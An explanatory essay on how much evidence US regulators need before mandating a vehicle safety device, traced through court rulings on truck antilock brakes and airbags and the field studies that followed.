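# Evidence required before a safety technology can be mandated

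## What has to be shown before a safety device can be required

A safety mandate is a legal duty to build a protective device, or a stated level of protection, into every new product of a given kind. The United States Department of Transportation issued one for seat belts in 1967. Its later rules on airbags and truck brakes were challenged in court, where much of the argument was about how much proof a regulator needs before it can impose a mandate. The evidentiary bar is the kind and amount of proof that makes a mandate lawful.

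Setting that bar is difficult because the best proof is usually field evidence, meaning data from a device in ordinary use, which accumulates only when people buy the device and use it. Many safety devices are expensive or irritating, and some mainly protect strangers, as better truck brakes protect the people in the car ahead, so buyers often don't choose them until the law requires it. A regulator who waits for a long record may be waiting for data that only the mandate would produce, but acting sooner may mean requiring millions of copies of a device that fails.

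In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) wrote for the Supreme Court that much of the technology for safer cars was "undeveloped or untested" when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, and that its effectiveness, cost and public acceptance had to be studied before the government could require it. People have disagreed ever since about how much study is enough, and legislators are now having a version of the same argument over safeguards for advanced AI systems.

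### Four questions that disputes run together

People who argue about a proposed mandate are often answering different questions. Those questions are easy to distinguish in a 2021 law on drunk-driving technology, which Congress attached to the vehicle safety statute in the U.S. Code's *§ 30111. Standards*.

Hazard evidence shows whether a hazard is real and how large it is. For example, Congress recorded that 10,142 people died in the United States in 2019 in crashes involving drivers with a blood alcohol level of .08 or higher.

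The evidence must also show that the remedy works. Congress recorded an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that technology able to detect impaired drivers, and to stop or limit the car, can prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. This figure appears a few lines from the count of 2019 deaths, but it is a prediction about equipment that was not yet standard. It equals more than nine in ten of the 2019 deaths, although the two figures may rest on different years. Preventing that many deaths would require a device that almost never misses an impaired driver.

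Remedy evidence is proof that a measure reduces the danger, works reliably and adds no new danger. A detector that wrongly judges a sober driver to be drunk, for example, could strand that driver somewhere dangerous. The law covers only systems that identify impairment "accurately", but does not specify how accurate they must be.

Before a safety device can be required, there must be evidence that industry can comply in time. The lead time, which is the gap between the issue of a rule and the date by which products must comply, is two to three years here. The evidence comes more from factories and suppliers than from crash statistics. One manufacturer told regulators in 1975 that a new truck brake standard had forced it to introduce 40,000 new part numbers.

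Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, which concerned that brake standard, Judge Ely (1978) accepted that heavy trucks needed better brakes, although no direct evidence showed how many accidents shorter stopping distances would prevent. But he struck down the 60 mph stopping distances because the antilock systems that trucks needed to meet them were failing on the road.

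### Kinds of evidence, from the drawing board to the road

Engineering analysis, which is reasoning from known quantities, is the kind of evidence furthest from real use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that writes US vehicle rules, first proposed requiring trucks to stop from 60 mph within 217 feet. It then raised the distance to 245 feet, saying this better reflected the friction of the test surface.

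Simulation puts the same sort of reasoning through a computer model. An engineer can drive a virtual car into the back of a virtual trailer a thousand times, with guard designs that nobody has yet welded. (Older court decisions use the word differently. When Judge Wright (1979), in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, discussed "simulations", he meant staged crashes with real cars.)

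Laboratory and track tests use the physical device under controlled conditions. The Department of Transportation ran more than 2,000 crash tests of airbags in the decade after 1969, some with dummies, some with human volunteers and a few with cadavers and baboons.

A pilot fleet, or demonstration programme, puts the device on public roads in limited numbers to produce field evidence or public acceptance before a general requirement. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman proposed a programme of up to 500,000 cars with passive restraints, which are airbags and automatic belts that protect people without any action on their part. Coleman had already found the technology feasible and wanted the fleet to win over the public.

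General use can expose problems that no test track will. Seat belts work very well when worn, but by July 1969, two years after the seat belt rule, the Department had concluded that far too few people wore them.

Evidence gathered closer to real use is usually better, but not always. Surveys of drivers whose cars had automatic belts found a usage rate more than double that of manual belts. NHTSA refused to project that result onto the whole country, because those cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical motorists. White faulted the agency on other grounds but left that judgement to it. Any field record gathered before a mandate has the same problem, since people who choose a device may treat it differently from people who are required to have it.

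### What the vehicle safety statute requires

Under the U.S. Code, every vehicle safety standard must be "practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms". The Secretary of Transportation must also "consider relevant available motor vehicle safety information" and whether the standard is "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate" for the type of vehicle. These provisions do not require field evidence, and "available" suggests that the Secretary may work with whatever information exists, but they do not guarantee that this information will be enough.

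Most of the litigation has been about what the individual words mean. A House committee explained in 1966 that "practicable" includes technological ability and economic factors. Wright added public acceptance, reasoning that a system is hardly practicable if it annoys motorists so much that they disable it. Ely borrowed an earlier court's definition of "objective", which requires that a test give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions, and that compliance depend on instrument readings rather than opinion.

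A test can be objective and still be impracticable. NHTSA specified the coefficient of friction of the surface on which it would check truck brakes. Ely found this objective, since a given coefficient is the same for everybody. He also found it impracticable, because the friction of a real track changes with time and wear, so a manufacturer could be sure of passing only by building to a stricter standard than the published one.

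The 1966 Act's definition of "motor vehicle safety" covers protection against unreasonable risk from the design, construction or performance of vehicles. Ely emphasized "performance". On his reading, a device that makes vehicles more dangerous in use does not meet the need for safety, even if it should work in theory.

The vehicle rules in these cases were performance standards, which set a required result and let the manufacturer choose the device. A design standard names the device, so the evidence must be about that device. Under a performance standard, the regulator has to show that some device can achieve the result and also guess which one manufacturers will choose. In 1977, NHTSA expected 60% of new cars to meet its passive restraint rule with airbags. By 1981, manufacturers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly belts that owners could permanently detach,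 and the agency no longer believed its forecast of lives saved.

A regulator must still prove that a device works if, in practice, a performance standard can't be met without it. NHTSA said its truck rule did not require antilock brakes, only that trucks stop in a short distance without locking their wheels. Ely looked at what manufacturers had said about meeting the rule and concluded that it did require antilock brakes in practice.

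### Who sets the bar

A legislature can decide in the statute itself how much must be shown before a safety device is required. In 2021 Congress set four different thresholds in a single section of one act on underride, in which a car slides beneath a trailer and the trailer enters the passenger compartment. For rear guards, it ordered a rule requiring them to protect a car that hits at 35 mph, either in the centre or across half its width. For a hit across 30% of the width, it ordered the same protection only if the Secretary finds that such a rule would satisfy the general statute. For side guards, it ordered more research first, and standards "if warranted". For rear crashes at up to 65 mph, it ordered only research.

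An agency's own decisions also set how much evidence it requires. Coleman wanted his demonstration programme before any mandate. His successor, Brock Adams, reopened the matter four months after Coleman's decision and ordered passive restraints without the programme. Both men worked under the same statute and expected the restraints to prevent roughly 9,000 deaths a year, but they disagreed about how the public would react, which Coleman called "a matter of judgment".

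An executive order issued by President Clinton, which the Congressional Research Service (2021) described as still in effect, requires agencies other than the independent regulatory ones to send significant rules to a White House office before publishing them. For the most economically significant rules, agencies must also show that the benefits justify the costs. This is harder for a device with no track record, because its benefits have to be predicted.

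Courts can require more evidence after a standard has been issued. Ely held that NHTSA could not enforce a standard requiring antilock brakes until it had more convincing data on the reliability and safety of equipped trucks in use.

### How a rule is made and challenged

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make decisions, sets the ordinary procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021), an agency must generally begin by publishing a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The public then typically has at least 30 days to comment, and the agency must review the comments and may change the proposal. A final vehicle safety rule normally takes effect between 180 days and one year after the agency issues it. The Secretary of Transportation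 can choose another date for good cause but must publish the reasons.

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under the law in 1978, a false certificate could bring civil fines of up to $800,000, and the maker of a non-complying vehicle had to recall it or pay to fix it. This partly explains why companies fight over the friction of a test track.

Under the 1966 Act, anyone "adversely affected" by a standard could ask a federal court of appeals to review it. In *Pacific Legal Foundation*, Wright rejected two opposing challenges to the passive restraint rule. One group of petitioners complained that the rule had too little evidence behind it, while Ralph Nader and the group Public Citizen complained that it would take effect too slowly.

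Courts reviewing a rule usually ask whether it is "arbitrary and capricious". Justice White gave the standard account of this test in *State Farm*. The agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The rule fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to its expertise. Judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's or uphold the rule for reasons the agency never gave.

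The "substantial evidence" test requires enough evidence that a judge would let a jury decide the point. The Administrative Procedure Act applies it to formal proceedings with a closed record. Judge Scalia argued in *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (1984) that, despite its stricter-sounding name, it requires the same factual support as the "arbitrary and capricious" test, because a finding of fact that rests on insubstantial evidence is arbitrary. The substantial evidence test differs in requiring that this support be in the closed record. Niesel reports in *Arbitrary and Capricious x Artificial Intelligence* that most courts now treat the tests as having converged. However, Scalia noted that the Fifth Circuit had read "substantial evidence" in the Consumer Product Safety Act as requiring closer scrutiny, so the choice of test could still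 matter for some products.

Neither test requires a particular kind of evidence. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require agencies to conduct or commission their own studies. Courts are also sometimes especially deferential to scientific and technical predictions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*. But two 2024 decisions make agency rules easier to challenge. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court put a clean air rule on hold because the agency had probably failed to respond adequately to one particular comment. A safety regulator could face the same problem if it doesn't properly answer a comment that its chosen device is unreliable. And since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own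 statute, so they decide what "practicable" means. Where Congress has given an agency discretion with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable", courts only enforce the limits of that discretion. Both words appear in the vehicle statute and probably give NHTSA some discretion.

White accepted that an agency may decline to issue a safety standard if it is unsure that the standard would work. Once the standard is in place, however, the agency cannot drop it merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". It must explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is dropping the standard before looking for more. Uncertainty therefore tends to keep the existing law in place, which for a new device usually means no requirement.

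There are three views on what evidence a regulator should have before requiring a safety device. The first is that it should have field evidence that the device is reliable and safe. The second is that it may rely on predictions from tests and analysis, provided that it explains its reasoning and monitors what happens on the road. The third is that it should pass a conditional mandate early, and make the mandate's start or continuation depend on a test or finding written down in advance.

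## The case for proof in use first: truck antilock brakes

When a safety device spreads through ordinary sales, the first buyers find its faults while most people are still driving vehicles without it. Under a mandate, every new vehicle carries the device from the compliance date, along with any fault that the tests missed, and a buyer who distrusts it can only keep an old vehicle.

The danger of mandating an unproven device depends on what happens when it fails. A rear-view mirror that falls off leaves the driver no worse off than if the car had never had one. But some devices change the design of the whole vehicle. If engineers make a truck's brakes stronger because they expect a computer to control them, a truck whose computer fails may be more dangerous than the model it replaced.

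Causing harm by requiring a bad device is also different from failing to prevent it by not yet requiring a good one. In the 1978 truck brake case, Ely turned this distinction into a legal duty. NHTSA had to make sure, "with all reasonable probability", that its rules did not leave the roads more dangerous than they were before the government intervened. That comparison does not count the people whom a working device would have saved in the meantime.

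### Trucks that depended on a computer

A driver who brakes too hard can lock the wheels, and the tyres then slide instead of rolling. NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) explains that a sliding tyre loses the forces that keep a vehicle stable. If the rear wheels lock, the truck may jackknife, with the tractor folding round towards its trailer. If the front wheels lock, the driver can't steer. An antilock system senses when a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake so that the tyre can grip again.

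Many trucks needed much stronger front brakes to meet the stopping distances in Standard 121, the truck brake standard in Ely's case. To keep those brakes from locking the wheels for more than a moment, most manufacturers added antilock systems, which operators testified cost $1,200 to $1,500 per truck. If the antilock failed, the brakes were powerful enough to lock the front wheels, which steer the truck, and nothing would release them. Before the standard took effect, General Motors warned NHTSA that such a failure could mean "complete loss of vehicle control".

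NHTSA first proposed that trucks comply by January 1972, then postponed the date several times, once expressly to allow more testing in truck fleets. The standard applied to trailers from January 1975 and to trucks and buses from March 1975. NHTSA also repeatedly relaxed the required stopping distance.

| Date | Longest permitted stop from 60 mph | NHTSA's reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
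| June 1970 (proposal) | 217 feet | |
| February 1971 | 245 feet | Friction of the test surface |
| May 1974 | 258 feet | Variation between mass-produced vehicles |
| 1975 | 277 feet | Weaker front brakes would make an antilock failure less dangerous |
| March 1976 | 293 feet | Poor handling in some trucks built to the standard |

(These figures come from Ely. In NHTSA's later account, the limit started at 216 feet and was still 245 feet when the standard took effect.) The permitted stopping distance grew by about a third over six years.

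NHTSA had some field evidence before 1975. When it received complaints about reliability in 1974, it replied that antilock had run for "millions of axle miles" with a failure rate like that of other truck equipment, and had caused no known accident. This evidence was weaker than it sounds, because a truck with antilock on five axles adds five axle miles for every mile it drives, and the figures came from an investigation of the companies that made the devices.

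In *Truck Brake Regulations*, a White House memorandum written the day before the trailer rule took effect, Duval (1974) advised President Ford to go ahead and described the technology as proven. A telegram to Ford five days earlier had called the brakes "not proven" and predicted more head-on crashes. A lot of money depended on the standard by then. Duval noted that suppliers had invested $250 million and hired 3,000 to 4,000 people. One supplier, Wagner Electric, argued that delay might itself be dangerous, because manufacturers with half-converted factories could end up building trucks with the aggressive new brakes but only part of the rest of the system.

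Coleman told a senator in 1975 that an important reason for not postponing the truck brake standard was that the compliance date was close and companies had already committed so much money and employment. A year later he wanted a demonstration programme before he would require passive restraints. The truck brake decision illustrates another reason to get the evidence first. Once a compliance date is close, stopping is expensive, and regulators have to weigh doubts about reliability against factories and jobs. Eaton, which supplied axles and brakes, drew a different lesson. It wrote that it had developed its antilock system in direct response to the standard, and that the government could not expect companies to make such investments again if it might back out with days to go.

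### What happened on the road

When NHTSA called a public hearing for October 1975, it already knew of eight safety defects in the new systems, and manufacturers were recalling vehicles. Radio interference could make the antilock system malfunction and the brakes fail without warning, and this was still happening a year after the standard took effect. According to Roads & Bridges' *Truck Tracks*, a trade-press account, using a two-way radio in the cab sometimes applied the brakes.

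The warning lamps were also unreliable. Some stayed dark when the antilock system had failed, and others flashed continuously, so drivers or fleet managers sometimes disconnected them. Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses when they arrived.

Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, checked some of its trailers and reported that 65% of the antilock devices were malfunctioning. General Motors found 59% not working in its own spot check, although it had told users to report defects. In March 1976, Consolidated did a second survey at the request of a House subcommittee and found faulty antilock devices on 48% of trailers.

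These statistics are poor. Ely admitted that they covered few vehicles, and NHTSA could not say whether the faults affected only certain models. Consolidated bought trucks, so it also had a financial interest in the outcome. Ely's footnote dates the General Motors letter to April 1974, eleven months before the truck rule took effect. If that date is right, the 59% figure is for equipment older than the mandate. But NHTSA had almost no better data to counter them.

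### What the court held

Ely objected to NHTSA's evidence that the faults had been remedied. At oral argument in July 1976, the agency's lawyers admitted that it had done no compliance testing since the standard took effect. Its only reliability testing before the standard took effect was in a 1971 study that did not include stops at the higher speeds. NHTSA relied instead on the testimony of some manufacturers, the lack of reported accidents caused by antilock, and tests of three tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975. Ely found these methods inadequate because the faults were appearing with use, not at the factory. Since NHTSA had received substantial evidence of danger, its failure to test more was an abuse of discretion.

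The judge struck down the 60 mph stopping distances, which removed the need for heavier axles and antilock brakes. He held only that NHTSA needed more convincing data on the "reliability and safety of vehicles that are equipped with antilock and in use" before it could enforce a standard requiring antilock. He did not say how many trucks or miles would be enough.

A few lines earlier, Ely had stated the test more strictly, writing that the requirements should stay suspended until NHTSA had evidence that the new brakes "do not create the possibility of greater danger". Taken literally, that test is impossible to pass, since any device might fail at a bad moment. His reasonable probability version is easier to apply.

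NHTSA may also have partly fixed the problem before the court ruled. According to the agency's later account, the lawsuit attacked the 245-foot limit, and the 293-foot limit adopted in March 1976, two years before the ruling, no longer required such aggressive front brakes. But NHTSA had tested three tractor-trailers, too few to make a strong case that the change had worked.

Seven months after the decision, Levin (1978) wrote on NHTSA's behalf in *FMVSS Interpretation* that the agency had never accepted that antilock could make the roads more dangerous. In the same letter, Levin told a trailer manufacturer that garages could now lawfully disconnect antilock systems already on trucks. The vehicle safety statute barred garages from disabling equipment installed to comply with a standard, but NHTSA read the ruling as invalidating the antilock requirement from its first day, so legally there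 had been no requirement to comply with.

Campbell and Carsten (1981), in *Fleet Accident Evaluation of FMVSS 121*, later found no evidence that vehicles built to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 121 were substantially safer. They recommended that future evaluations include limited pilot or demonstration programmes. Their result doesn't prove Ely right about the danger, because failing to find a large benefit is different from finding harm. A large benefit would have been surprising if close to half the antilock units weren't working.

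### Whether the ruling covers a device with no record

The case against NHTSA was unusually strong because the standard was already in force, there was evidence that it had added a danger, and the agency had not investigated properly. A regulator considering a device that nobody has used yet is in a different position because it has no field reports to examine.

Some of the opinion still applies to such a regulator. Ely held that the standard was unreasonable and impracticable "at the time it was put into effect", and he criticized the lack of testing both before and after that date. He also quoted a House committee's statement that standards cannot be "set in a vacuum" and must be based on reliable information. Taken on its own, the holding requires the data to come before enforcement.

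But the finding of abuse of discretion depends on the evidence of danger that NHTSA had received. Ely also relied on *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, an earlier decision that requires an agency to reconsider its timetable if a required device turns out to need more work. That requirement makes sense only if the agency may issue the standard before the device is finished. Ely barred NHTSA from enforcing an antilock requirement without field evidence, but not from issuing one. An agency could issue a rule with a long lead time and put trial vehicles on the road before the compliance date.

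The narrower reading therefore fits the opinion better. A regulator may require a new device based on good tests, but must investigate credible reports that the device is making things worse, and must hold off enforcement if it can't answer them. The decision also comes from a single federal appeals court, whose rulings bind only the federal courts in its group of western states. The Supreme Court later said that the Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require agencies to do their own studies. That is another reason for caution, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Ely relied partly on research duties in the vehicle safety statute.

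Smolkin (1993), then acting head of NHTSA, told a senator that the ruling had "effectively precluded" any new antilock requirement for heavy vehicles until the agency had built up a record of reliability in use. Clarke (1991), in *Reliability, maintainability and durability of heavy truck ABS systems*, called a field evaluation a "necessary pre-step" to reconsidering the requirement. Both were writing about the device that had failed in the 1970s, and neither claimed that every new safety device must be proven in use first.

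When NHTSA did issue a new antilock rule, a different appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, upheld it in *Washington v. Department of Transportation* (1996). The court called the rule a "carefully developed safety standard" and did not cite the 1978 decision. The ruling is weak evidence of what the law requires. The challenger, William Washington, represented himself and had a mechanical alternative to electronic antilock. He argued, among other things, that NHTSA had specified a design instead of a level of performance. The court had no reason to say whether less field evidence would have been enough.

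### Building a record without a mandate

After the 1978 ruling, US manufacturers stopped developing and producing antilock brakes for heavy vehicles. According to NHTSA, one of them, A-C Sparkplug, went from making about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984. This is awkward for anyone who wants proof in use first, because the court had asked for data from trucks on the road, and its decision removed the requirement that was putting antilock brakes on those trucks.

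NHTSA had to assemble the evidence itself. It ran track tests in Ohio in the early 1980s, and in 1987 it studied trucks in Europe and Australia, where some operators already used antilock brakes. About 4.5% of trucks and tractors in Western Europe had them by then. NHTSA estimated from interviews and company surveys that one or two antilock components failed each month for every 1,000 vehicles.

The American fleet study began in 1988. According to Clarke, 17 fleets in six cities ran each of 200 tractors with antilock brakes for two years, and 50 trailers joined the study in late 1990. NHTSA followed 88 tractors and 35 trailers without antilock for comparison. Recorders on the vehicles monitored the systems, and researchers interviewed drivers and mechanics.

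The tractors covered nearly 40 million miles. About 63% of them needed attention to their antilock systems because of normal wear, although about three-quarters of the 421 incidents involved only an inspection or adjustment. Nineteen major components failed, and NHTSA pointed out that it had predicted between 4 and 20 failures from the European data. But multiplying the European rate by 200 tractors and 24 months gives only 5 to 10, so the American systems failed about twice as often as that simple estimate suggests. Even so, keeping the antilock systems working cost only about a twentieth of a cent per mile and raised the tractors' maintenance costs by less than 1%.

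Truck operators were not convinced. United Parcel Service told NHTSA that 40% of a sample of its new trucks had arrived from the factory with the antilock warning lamp on. The American Trucking Associations, which had helped bring the 1978 case, cited a carrier whose records showed six to thirteen times as many repairs as the study, and said that the test trucks had benefited from close monitoring. NHTSA had not seen the records but suspected that the carrier had counted minor adjustments as repairs.

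NHTSA's follow-up gives some support to the point about monitoring. In the 13 fleets that kept maintaining their antilock systems after the trial, 97% of the tractors had working systems. In three fleets that stopped maintaining them, two-thirds of the systems no longer worked. A trial can show that antilock works for operators who maintain it, but a mandate also applies to operators who won't. The Federal Highway Administration, which set rules for trucks in service, announced that it intended to require operators to keep the systems working.

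The new rule also made antilock failure less dangerous. It did not require the aggressive front brakes of the 1970s, so a truck whose antilock system failed would normally still have ordinary brakes. NHTSA acknowledged a few cases of antilock malfunctions weakening the underlying brakes, and attributed them to defective components. The change in brake design probably did as much to answer Ely's objection as the reliability figures did. A device can be mandated on less evidence if its failure leaves people about as safe as they were without it.

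NHTSA issued the rule on 10 March 1995, almost 17 years after the court's decision. It applied to tractors from March 1997, 22 years after the earlier rule's compliance date for trucks, and to trailers and other air-braked trucks and buses from March 1998. European countries that adopted a common antilock rule had been applying it to new types of heavy truck since October 1991.

Collecting field evidence took up only part of that gap. The tractor study took less than four years, from late 1988 to its report in March 1992, but more than ten years had passed before it began. Congress told the Transportation Department in 1991 to start a rulemaking on truck brakes. NHTSA wrote that antilock technology had "advanced dramatically" since the mid-1970s, so a fleet study in 1979 might well have confirmed that the devices weren't ready.

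The forecast of maintenance costs held up after the mandate. Allen's *An in-service analysis of maintenance and repair expenses* used repair receipts from 13 fleets with more than 4,000 vehicles, mostly from 2000 to 2003. Maintaining antilock brakes cost about $10 a year per tractor and $3 per trailer, close to NHTSA's forecast of roughly $3 to $27 per vehicle, although the figures may use different years' dollars. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ABS Accounts for 3% Crash Reduction* (2010) reported a modest safety benefit, an estimated 3% fewer police-reported crashes for tractor-trailers. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* later recorded a cut in the permitted stopping distance from 60 mph for most loaded tractors, from 355 feet to 250, compared with the 245 feet the agency had set in 1971.

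## The case for acting on tests and reasoned prediction: airbags

General Motors had planned to sell 100,000 cars with airbags a year, but by June 1976, after three model years, it had sold fewer than 10,000 in total and was about to drop the option. In April 1977, GM told Transportation Secretary Brock Adams that there was a "great need for more field experience" with airbags, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Background Manual On The Occupant Restraint Issue* (1978). At the same hearing, Ford called the existing experience "anecdotal and insufficient".

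The Institute was campaigning for a mandate, but the sales figures come from a public notice by the Department of Transportation (1976). They illustrate the main argument for acting before field evidence exists. Manufacturers decide whether to build a new safety device, so they largely decide how much field evidence there will be. If the law always required field evidence first, they could delay a mandate indefinitely by not selling the device, even if they were acting in good faith. GM blamed weak demand, and the Department thought the economy, a lack of advertising and public apathy about safety might all have contributed.

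Adams kept asking witnesses at the hearing why carmakers had almost stopped developing passive restraints once the government stopped pressing them. American Motors replied that it was a "very complex and intricate subject".

### Requiring a device that is not ready

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers challenged in court a version of Standard 208, the occupant protection standard, that required passive restraints in all new cars from August 1975. They argued that the 1966 Act let NHTSA require only what manufacturers could achieve with devices already developed. Peck (1972), in *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation*, rejected that argument for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He reasoned that if NHTSA had to wait for manufacturers to improve their cars voluntarily, the country would be back where it was before the Act.

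The judge also relied on the word "practicable". He thought the House committee's instruction to consider technological ability would be pointless if every standard had to rest on an existing device. Carmakers had asked Congress to limit standards to devices that were available, or could become available within a reasonable time, at costs in proportion to their benefits. Congress did not adopt that wording, and he refused to add it.

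NHTSA still could not demand the impossible or drive a manufacturer out of business, though it could make companies spend more on safety research than they would choose to. If a device still needed work as the deadline approached, manufacturers or developers could show this to the agency, which should then decide whether to postpone, change or abandon the requirement. This left companies to show that a device wasn't ready, whereas after the truck brake decision NHTSA had to show that antilock brakes were ready.

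Peck's own evidence that airbags were practicable was thin, and much of it came from companies developing them. Eaton said it had largely dealt with the noise of the bag inflating and expected to soon remove the danger to a child standing near the dashboard. GM had announced in 1970 that all its 1975 cars would have passive protection, but by February 1972 it was planning an experimental run of no more than 1,000 cars. Ford had just delivered the first of 200 test cars to the insurer Allstate.

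Seat belts had a far better record than airbags. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 mph. But only 1 to 5% of Americans used both belts. The court left NHTSA to choose between a proven device that few people used and a less proven one that worked automatically.

The manufacturers did win their challenge to the crash dummy. NHTSA had adopted a specification written by the Society of Automotive Engineers that allowed the dummy's neck to be very stiff or very flexible. The neck's stiffness affected the forces on the head, so the same car might pass with one dummy and fail with another. The society's subcommittee thought the specification could serve only as a guide. NHTSA called the dummy the best available and promised not to penalize a manufacturer for a failed test if differences between dummies caused the failure.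 Peck called that promise "illusory" because NHTSA would decide what had caused the failure.

He held that the government could make companies develop a new safety device, but not the instrument for testing it at the same time. He struck out the dummy provision and told NHTSA to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time after it had specified a better dummy. The court therefore demanded more certainty about the test than about the device. This is reasonable, because engineers can't work towards a difficult target if their measure of progress changes from one dummy to the next. The demand was also fairly easy to meet. NHTSA revised the dummy in 1973, whereas the field record for truck antilock brakes took until the 1990s.

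### Coleman's fleet and Adams's mandate

While the government delayed passive restraints, most carmakers met the standard with an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats fastened their belts. Belt use in those cars rose above 60% in 1974, then fell to 40% as owners disabled the interlocks. Congress banned the requirement later that year. Coleman, who became Transportation Secretary soon afterwards, expected the public to resist passive restraints too.

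In its notice of June 1976, the Department of Transportation estimated how many lives each restraint would save if every car had it.

| Restraint | Assumed use | Deaths prevented a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lap and shoulder belts | 15%, plus 5% wearing the lap belt only | 3,000 |
| Lap and shoulder belts | 70% | 11,500 |
| Automatic belts | 60% | 8,200 |
| Airbags across the front seats | 20% also wearing lap belts | 11,200 |

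The first row was NHTSA's estimate of American seat belt use at the time. Belts would save about as many lives as airbags if 70% of people wore them, as they did in Australian cities, where the law required it. But Coleman and Adams both concluded that the United States could not pass such laws.

The airbag estimate was based on engineering judgement and laboratory simulations. On the road, NHTSA had documented only 89 airbag deployments, in crashes that killed four people and caused at least moderate injuries to 20 others. The Department thought this was probably too little data to calculate effectiveness precisely.

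The federal government could have paid for a field test, at a cost of $50 million to $150 million, which weakens the claim that only a mandate can produce field evidence. Critics said the test could delay the benefits of passive restraints by as much as five years. It would have cost much less than a mandate. At the Department's estimate of $190 a car, airbags for 10 million new cars would cost $1.9 billion a year, before subtracting the cost of the belts they replaced.

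In December 1976 Coleman chose his demonstration programme instead. He planned to contract with four manufacturers to build the cars for the 1980 and 1981 model years. Besides worrying about public resistance, he objected to a mandate on principle. He thought the government should give more weight than usual to individual choice, since passive restraints mainly protect the person who uses them. William Haddon, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, replied that children, adult passengers and people who bought the car second-hand would have no choice.

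Adams thought Coleman had learned the wrong lesson from the interlock. He argued that motorists hated it because it made them do something, which passive restraints would not. His June 1977 rule required passive restraints in the largest cars from September 1981, in medium-sized cars a year later and in all cars from September 1983. Small cars came last because airbags were hardest to fit in them, although people in small cars were dying at higher rates.

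Coleman's agreements with the manufacturers stopped binding them if a new rulemaking went ahead. Adams asked them to continue anyway, but Ford withdrew. Eaton, which had long supported airbags and hoped to supply them, urged Adams to return to Coleman's plan. After the rule came out, GM and Ford both said they would offer airbags on some full-size cars from the 1981 model year, before the rule required them to. This gives some support to the idea that a mandate leads to field evidence before it takes effect, but GM had made a bigger promise in 1970 and dropped it.

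### From crash tests to a forecast

The Pacific Legal Foundation, one of the groups that sued over Adams's rule, accepted that seat belts worked, including automatic ones, but challenged the evidence for airbags. Wright upheld the rule in 1979, two and a half years before any car had to comply.

NHTSA's 2,000 crash tests included 188 with human volunteers and 274 with dummies, at speeds up to 50 mph. After the manufacturers successfully challenged the dummies in the Sixth Circuit, the agency modified them to meet the court's objections and ran 156 of the dummy tests with the modified versions, which improved its evidence.

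NHTSA estimated how many deaths and injuries each restraint would prevent by multiplying its effectiveness when used, the share of people who would use it, and the number of casualties expected without it. For serious injuries in frontal crashes, it estimated that an airbag with a lap belt would prevent 66% and a lap belt alone 40%. But if only one person in five wears the belt, it prevents just 8% of those injuries. NHTSA assumed 98% use for airbags, so much of their advantage came from occupants not having to do anything.

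The result was a forecast of about 9,000 fewer deaths a year. (The U.S. Supreme Court later gave NHTSA's figure as 12,000. The difference may be the 3,000 or so people whom belts were already saving.)

Some field evidence supported the Foundation. About 12,000 cars with airbags were on American roads, and five people had died in them in frontal crashes, although NHTSA's estimates implied no more than one death. Wright thought the sample was too small to undermine the forecast, because it covered just over 200 crashes, while a leading study of seat belts had used more than 15,000. He also considered several of the deaths extraordinary. One victim was an infant lying unrestrained on the front seat, another died in a head-on crash at a combined speed of more than 100 mph, and a third died when a tractor-trailer crushed the driver's side of the car.

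The point about extraordinary deaths is weaker than the point about the sample. NHTSA never claimed that airbags would save everyone, so its forecast of one death should already have allowed for some crashes that nobody could survive. Removing those crashes from the count but not from the forecast makes airbags look better than they were. But the count of five deaths may cover a longer period than the forecast, which is another reason not to read too much into the gap. The judge took the comparison from an April 1976 study, yet two months later the Department knew of only four deaths.

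Airbags did better at preventing injuries. Adams estimated that the fleet's frontal crashes between 1973 and 1975 would have caused 60 injuries without airbags, and found reports of 29. This 52% reduction is smaller than the two-thirds in NHTSA's calculation, though the two figures may cover different kinds of injury.

GM and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety disagreed about what crashes of airbag-equipped cars showed. GM said it could not see a "very distinct difference" in fatalities and aggravated injuries between drivers with deployed airbags and unrestrained drivers. The Institute reported a 70% reduction in fatal and serious injuries in severe frontal crashes. There had been too few crashes to settle the disagreement.

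Wright also had a legal reason for accepting the crash tests. He agreed with the Sixth Circuit that the Act authorized standards the industry could not yet meet. He reasoned that NHTSA could not develop such standards without relying heavily on experiments.

### Children and other risks

An airbag can also inflate when there is no crash. NHTSA knew of three cases on the road, none of which caused a collision or an injury. It estimated a person's lifetime chance of being in a car when this happened at one in 200. In tests, volunteers mostly kept control of the car when an airbag went off. But the researchers had told them to expect something, so they were probably more alert than ordinary drivers.

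Wright held that the Act did not require a safety device to be harmless and let the Secretary weigh the injuries it caused against those it prevented.

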